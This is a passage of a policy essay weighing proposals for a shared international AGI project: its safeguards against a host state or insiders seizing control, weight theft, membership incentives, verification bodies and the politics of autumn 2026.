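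Splitting the key is mathematically sound, but it protects the weights only while they are stored. To run the model, the chips need the weights in readable form. Chip makers offer protected areas that hide data even from the machine's owner, but Brundage noted in 2024 that a full-size model did not fit inside them. Engineers with physical control of a running data centre might therefore copy the weights without any share of the key. These engineers might already work for the host, since the project would contract development out to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

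A kill switch that works by sending a signal has a similar weakness, because soldiers who hold the building can cut the line. Chips that stop by default would be safer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a RAND proposal for chips that run only with a valid licence. If six founders had to renew the licence every few days, a host that seized the building would soon have idle machines, unless it could tamper with the chips. RAND expected the technology to take several years to develop.

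MacAskill suspects the United States would refuse shared kill switches. His fallback, in a footnote to the Forethought newsletter, is that each founding country would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own at any time. This is a much weaker safeguard, because if the United States seized the sites on its soil, its allies could destroy only the chips they still controlled, which would leave the United States with the only working part of the project.

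The safeguards would make a quiet takeover difficult. The host would have to break the treaty openly, and the other members would have some time to respond. Their best remaining threat would be to withhold chip-making equipment, some of which only the Netherlands can provide. Forethought points out that this dependence could end once the United States had its own industry or enough chips to build AGI. The allies would then have the least leverage just when the host was most tempted to take over. A better treaty would put well over half the chips outside the largest member's territory, though MacAskill's doubts about kill switches suggest that Washington would resist this too.

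### Inspectors and insiders

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how to run an AGI project under the US government but doesn't recommend one. The wider problem of concentrated power is outside the scope of that report. Its proposals are still useful against insiders because they divide authority within the project.

An internal audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for ways those rules could fail. A special inspector general, like the one Congress created for Afghan reconstruction, could lead it. American inspectors general can demand records and take complaints from whistleblowers. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people who wanted to proceed would not also be judging the danger. A supermajority of a civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would have to approve each important step, including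 the use of a model inside the project. That requirement would close the gap in MacAskill's treaty.

Junior staff would have some power too. Any of them could immediately halt a training run, although a longer halt would need senior approval. A worker with a safety complaint could stay anonymous by having a representative present it to a panel outside the worker's chain of command.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a detailed plan for responding to an internal coup, which might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention. In a national project, the difficulty is who would give the order. The suggested models for the board are American nuclear regulators, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The president also commands the armed forces. So the plan could work against rogue managers, but probably not against a president who was part of the plot.

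A shared project could guard better against plotters if each of the nine founding governments appointed its own inspectors, with full access to the models and training records. Plotters would then have to deceive or recruit officials from all nine governments. The host country's army would still be the nearest to the data centre, so foreign inspectors could raise the alarm but not retake the building.

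*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single state that signed. Giving members equal votes would make it harder for one government to capture the project, but might leave no member strong enough to discipline the project's leaders.

### Compared with the alternatives

In a US-only project, one government would have control from the start and wouldn't need to seize it. Even weak allied votes and foreign inspectors would be an improvement on that for as long as they worked. A president who wanted the AI to serve one person would also have more people to get past in a shared project.

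But if the safeguards failed, the result could be worse than a national project. The allies would already have contributed money, researchers and chip supplies, and banned frontier development at home. MacAskill tells American readers that his plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI". *AGI and World Government* notes that outsiders would find it harder to resist a coalition that owned the whole chip supply chain. Whether the shared project is safer than a national one therefore depends on how likely the safeguards are to hold, and nobody has tested them.

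Supporters have a harder time when the shared project is compared with private companies. Forethought considers a company the developer least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government is stronger and can monitor it and step in. A chief executive could still train an AGI to be loyal to one person, and company boards weren't designed to restrain political power. But rival companies would have the skill to notice, and the government could then intervene by force.

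Forethought expects that the state would intervene, hastily and without allies. If so, private development is only a slower route to a national project, and the shared project looks better. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a national project is far from inevitable. Two developers can both make money if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, antitrust law discourages monopolies, and a government can work with companies through defence contracts.

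Rising costs could still reduce the number of companies building frontier AI even without a shared project, in which case a merger would add less to concentration. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the largest training runs to need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which almost no company could afford. He concedes that the US-led allied project he describes would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

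For honest errors, whether one project is safer than several depends on the kind of error. Suppose, for illustration, that each project has a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic technical failure and that any one failure would ruin everyone. Five independent companies then face a combined risk of about 23 percent. To match the 5 percent risk of a single project, their scrutiny of one another would have to cut each company's risk to about 1 percent, which would be hard for competitors who keep their methods secret. The companies may also share blind spots, as the Centre for Future Generations argues.

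The risk of giving AI poor values is a reason to have several developers. If one company makes this mistake, people can compare its AI with the others and switch, whereas a monopoly would spread the mistake everywhere. A US-only project would have the same weakness, and it would hear from fewer countries than an international project before choosing its AI's values. Hadshar and Davidson sketch a compromise in which the central project does only the initial training and the safety tests, then shares models close to its best with several companies, which adapt and sell them. Engineers outside the project could then examine its work, but more people would have access to models worth stealing.

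## Would states and companies join, and would they stay?

Kill switches and divided keys can restrain a host country only if that country first joins a project that has them. Bostrom thinks several great powers might find a "CERN for AGI" more agreeable than a national project, but doubts it is practical. Existing companies would have little reason to support it, and governments would have to find huge sums. It would be slow to set up and would depend on new, untested rules. Hiring staff from many countries would also make theft easier.

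Supporters therefore have to recruit members, keep the project's secrets, work fast enough and stop members from defecting. Solving one of these problems can make another worse.

### Getting members in

The leading companies would give up the most by merging. Companies that were falling behind would gain more, so the first to volunteer might be the ones the project needed least. Bostrom doubts that a company able to pursue AGI on its own would want contract work for an international project. Brundage thinks the leaders might still join if they expected governments to nationalise them or regulate them out of existence, and that Nvidia might see a chance to sell more chips. He suspects that governments would have to give members special permission under antitrust law.

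Brundage's matched steps, in which companies take turns raising their contributions, are meant to spare any company from going first alone. If two companies each started with 1 percent of their computing power and kept tripling it, they would reach 81 percent in four increases, but the risk would grow each time. A company that goes from 1 to 3 percent risks 2 points if its partner doesn't match the increase, and by the last step, from 27 to 81 percent, it risks 54. Equal steps of 2 points would keep the risk constant, but each company would need 25 of them to reach 51 percent, which would take about two years at one step a month.

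Brundage would combine the steps with pledges that bind only once enough others have signed. It is hard to decide how many signatures should be enough. If four of the five leading companies sufficed, the fifth could stay out and try to overtake the others whenever they paused. If all five had to sign, any one of them could block the agreement. Governments could regulate any company that stayed out, but then compliance would depend mostly on the law rather than the pledges.

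In a piece published by Forethought, MacAskill lists inducements and threats that other countries could use to persuade the United States to join a shared project. As partners, they would share the costs, contribute researchers and help the project get priority access to advanced chips. If the United States insisted on building AGI alone, they could withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, and forbid their citizens to work on American projects. They could also start a joint project of their own, an "Airbus for AGI". Some countries might even threaten cyberattacks or war.

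MacAskill admits that many of these moves seem unlikely now. He thinks they would become plausible if governments expected an intelligence explosion. But he considers it more likely that American leaders will see AI as roughly as important as electricity. In that case cost-sharing matters more, but it is a weaker incentive than it looks. Members would invest in proportion to their equity, so the United States would pay at least 52 percent. If the project's training runs were three times as large as they would otherwise have been, the American share would be more than one and a half times the cost of the original run, though the United States would get more computing power for each dollar.

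China would have much less reason to join. MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. Ten percent of the equity would be reserved for countries in good standing, with half split equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 percent of the equity. It would also get cheap but restricted access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It could buy more equity but could never outvote the United States, and it would have to stop training frontier models on its own.

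The Soviet Union built Intersputnik with other socialist countries as a rival to Intelsat, and Bostrom adds that several other countries launched national or regional satellites. A great power with few votes in an American-led AGI project would likewise have a reason to build its own. But the consequences would be different, because two satellite networks can operate side by side, whereas a rival AGI project would shorten the lead that the shared project was supposed to create.

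### Keeping secrets

Theft would matter more to a shared AGI project than to a physics laboratory, which loses little when a visiting scientist takes its results home. Bostrom points out that the project's staff would come from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, and might take code or models before anyone had made them safe. American companies already face some of this risk because they also employ researchers from abroad, but a merged project would hold several companies' secrets, so one thief could take more.

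Brundage's plan would keep technical secrets separate, so that an engineer who knew how the project trained its models, for instance, would not need to know how it ran them cheaply. He admits that this would be hard on the project's culture and might be impossible. One reason for merging is to let engineers combine discoveries that their companies had kept from each other, and they can't do that if they aren't allowed to see those discoveries. The separation would also conflict with oversight. If nine governments each sent inspectors with full access to the models and training records, a spy among the inspectors could get around all the divisions.

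If dividing the secrets failed, Brundage would rely on the project's advantage in computing power. This advantage would help against a stolen algorithm, because the thief would still need a huge data centre to use it fully. It would help less against stolen weights, since running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one.

Physical isolation is another option. Lawfare describes an "Island model" from Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, in which a joint international laboratory would study superintelligence in a highly secure facility. Guards and searches would make it harder for one person to steal a model, but they would do less to stop a member government from questioning its own scientists when they came home.

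### Working fast enough

Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no international organisation ran a frontier AGI effort, and that no national government was publicly known to run one. He expects a treaty to take a long time and doubts that the resulting body could move as fast as a company.

Brundage concedes that his project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He would let companies handle whatever they do better, such as making chips, and avoid voting rules that weaken every decision until all members can accept it. He also wants members to discuss in advance how they would wind the project down if it failed.

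MacAskill's design would save more time. Nine governments would negotiate instead of nearly two hundred, their first agreement would be temporary, and an existing company would build the AI. Daily work could go about as fast as it does now. Most of the delay would come at major decisions, where supporters want some delay anyway. The effect of a deadlock is important, and it depends on which decisions need a supermajority. MacAskill requires one to deploy a model, so a deadlock would keep the model in the laboratory. But if the treaty required a supermajority to stop a training run, a deadlock would let the run continue.

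Slowness is a bigger problem for a catch-up project, which has to move faster than the companies ahead of it. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, an article by the Centre for Future Generations, lists "entrepreneurial leadership" as one of four critical requirements for a European project. A governing council of member states could easily hinder that kind of leadership.

### Stopping defection

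Even without seizing the data centres, a member could run a secret project or leave with what it had learned. Brundage expects the shared project's AI to help detect cheating, for example by analysing chip sales or noticing that certain scientists had stopped publishing. MacAskill would cut offenders off from all AI-related trade. But a government that expected to reach superintelligence first might not care about losing that trade.

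The United States tried to put atomic energy under joint control in 1946, when it presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would have controlled or inspected all work on nuclear fission, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

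Brundage accepts that his proposal is a lot like the Baruch Plan and might fail in the same way, but he sees two differences. AI began in companies rather than in a military programme, which he hopes will give it a better start. Its supply chain is also much narrower than that of nuclear weapons. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes a machine that is essential for advanced chips, whereas North Korea built nuclear weapons on a comparatively tiny budget. The supply chain is the better argument, although Brundage notes that China is rapidly building its own. AI's private origins could make agreement harder, because companies and their investors would have to accept the plan, not only governments.

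The comparison is strongest on the order of concessions. MacAskill's plan would again ask America's rivals to stop while an American-led project continued, and would share control more equally only later, if at all. Matched steps would be fairer because each side would give something up at every stage, but each would need to confirm that the other had done so. Brundage regards this kind of checking as unsolved, particularly how sceptical outsiders could verify that an AI system is safe without making it easier to steal.

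### Open global investment

Bostrom would avoid much of this bargaining by leaving AGI to companies whose shares people anywhere could buy. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules. Foreign states, including America's rivals, could own large stakes, with a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom says the model needs little or no new public money and could start immediately, since anyone can already buy shares in Alphabet or Meta.

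The host could still break its promise. Bostrom thinks an AGI company might be more vulnerable to this than a weapons maker, because it could earn enormous profits while people blamed it for destroying jobs. His safeguards include treaties, data centres abroad, and machines that stop unless enough countries keep sending them signed messages. These resemble MacAskill's safeguards and have similar weaknesses.

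The shareholders are another safeguard, because powerful Americans who stood to lose money would oppose a seizure. Their opposition might protect foreign investors from a special tax, but it would protect them less in a national emergency, when the government could compensate American shareholders, take control of the models and restrict sales abroad.

Bostrom also tests his model for inequality, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He puts world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A US national project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8 percent of humanity would have nothing. He gives no figure for a shared project, but by the same method, equal stakes for everyone in MacAskill's nine founding countries, about 9 percent of humanity, would score about 0.91. On this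 measure, open investment is more equal than a national project and about as equal as a small coalition.

Votes could be spread much less equally than profits. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares carry one. If a company's founders held 1 percent of the shares, all of them high-vote, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread too, but he also suggests giving high-vote shares to founders.

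Open investment would do little to slow the race. Bostrom hopes foreign investors with a stake in American AGI would feel less need to compete, but he admits this would not currently persuade rivals to abandon their own projects. The host government could suppress every company but one, but that would bring back the objections to a monopoly. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

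### A verification body first

Some campaigners for binding limits on AI regard a CERN for AI as a distraction. They think the most helpful version would be a pause followed by a merger of the leading companies, but that the heads of those companies would never agree to it. In their view, the realistic versions would do little for safety, because a new public laboratory would trail the leaders and a research centre could not make anyone use its findings. They want governments to agree first on red lines (things no developer may do) and then to create a verification body to enforce them. AI-Phi's *Are We Losing Control?* introduces Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, as the leader of one such effort, the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

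Their case assumes that the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, not a lack of research. This is only partly right. More research would not restrain a company that chose to ignore it. But as Brundage says, nobody yet knows how to keep AI aligned with human values as it becomes more intelligent, and governments could not safely lift a ban until someone did. Some red lines also need research before anyone can enforce them. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce a rule against AI that automates AI research, they would need a reliable test for that ability. Governments could start by limiting computing power while researchers worked on the tests.

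An exclusive project would need much the same inspectors. Under MacAskill's treaty, members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Non-members would have to show that they had not exceeded the limit without permission. If inspectors could not detect a secret training run, the ban would fail with or without a shared laboratory. Supporters of an exclusive project therefore lose little by starting with the verification body. The shared project would also give members a reason to obey the rules, because they would own part of the AGI.

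Inspection has a mixed record. Lawfare reviewed how the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart, the OPCW, handled challenges in Iran, Syria and Russia, and warned that anyone designing an IAEA for AI must take account of both agencies' well-documented problems. Watson, in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*, rejects the model outright. Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, are more hopeful. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that states have governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before and must now do the same for AI.

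The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the campaigners cite nuclear history as a case where agreement came before the institution. The actual order helps their practical case, because it suggests that governments could set up an inspectorate before agreeing on a ban. But Bostrom warns that an IAEA-style agency for AI could take years or decades to develop.

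In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) prefers many connected bodies to one overseer. On the internet, for example, one organisation develops technical standards and others manage addresses in their own regions. A similar arrangement for AI could give governments expertise that does not come from the companies they regulate. The model is less convincing for enforcing a ban, because networks follow internet standards to connect with one another, whereas an AI developer could gain a great deal by breaking a limit that its rivals obeyed.

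### The politics of autumn 2026

By September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis backed him but did not help to work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

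On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary safety commitments and note that "super intelligence" here means AI. President Trump ordered the name change the same day (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

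The accord is weak evidence that a shared project is feasible. It shows that an American president can get leading developers and their main chip supplier to sign the same document. But the signatories remain competitors, and because the commitments are voluntary, a company could abandon them when they became burdensome.

In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Komaitis, writing in October, counts more than 30 countries and says the leaders of Finland and Norway organised the call. He says the proposed body could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. In November, the UN secretary-general urged countries to establish AI safeguards within a year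 (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

Germany and Canada, two of MacAskill's proposed founders, joined the September call, but the United States did not (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). MacAskill suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, because they would have more bargaining power together. The countries behind the call could become that coalition, though so far they have asked for testing and oversight, not for a share in building AGI.
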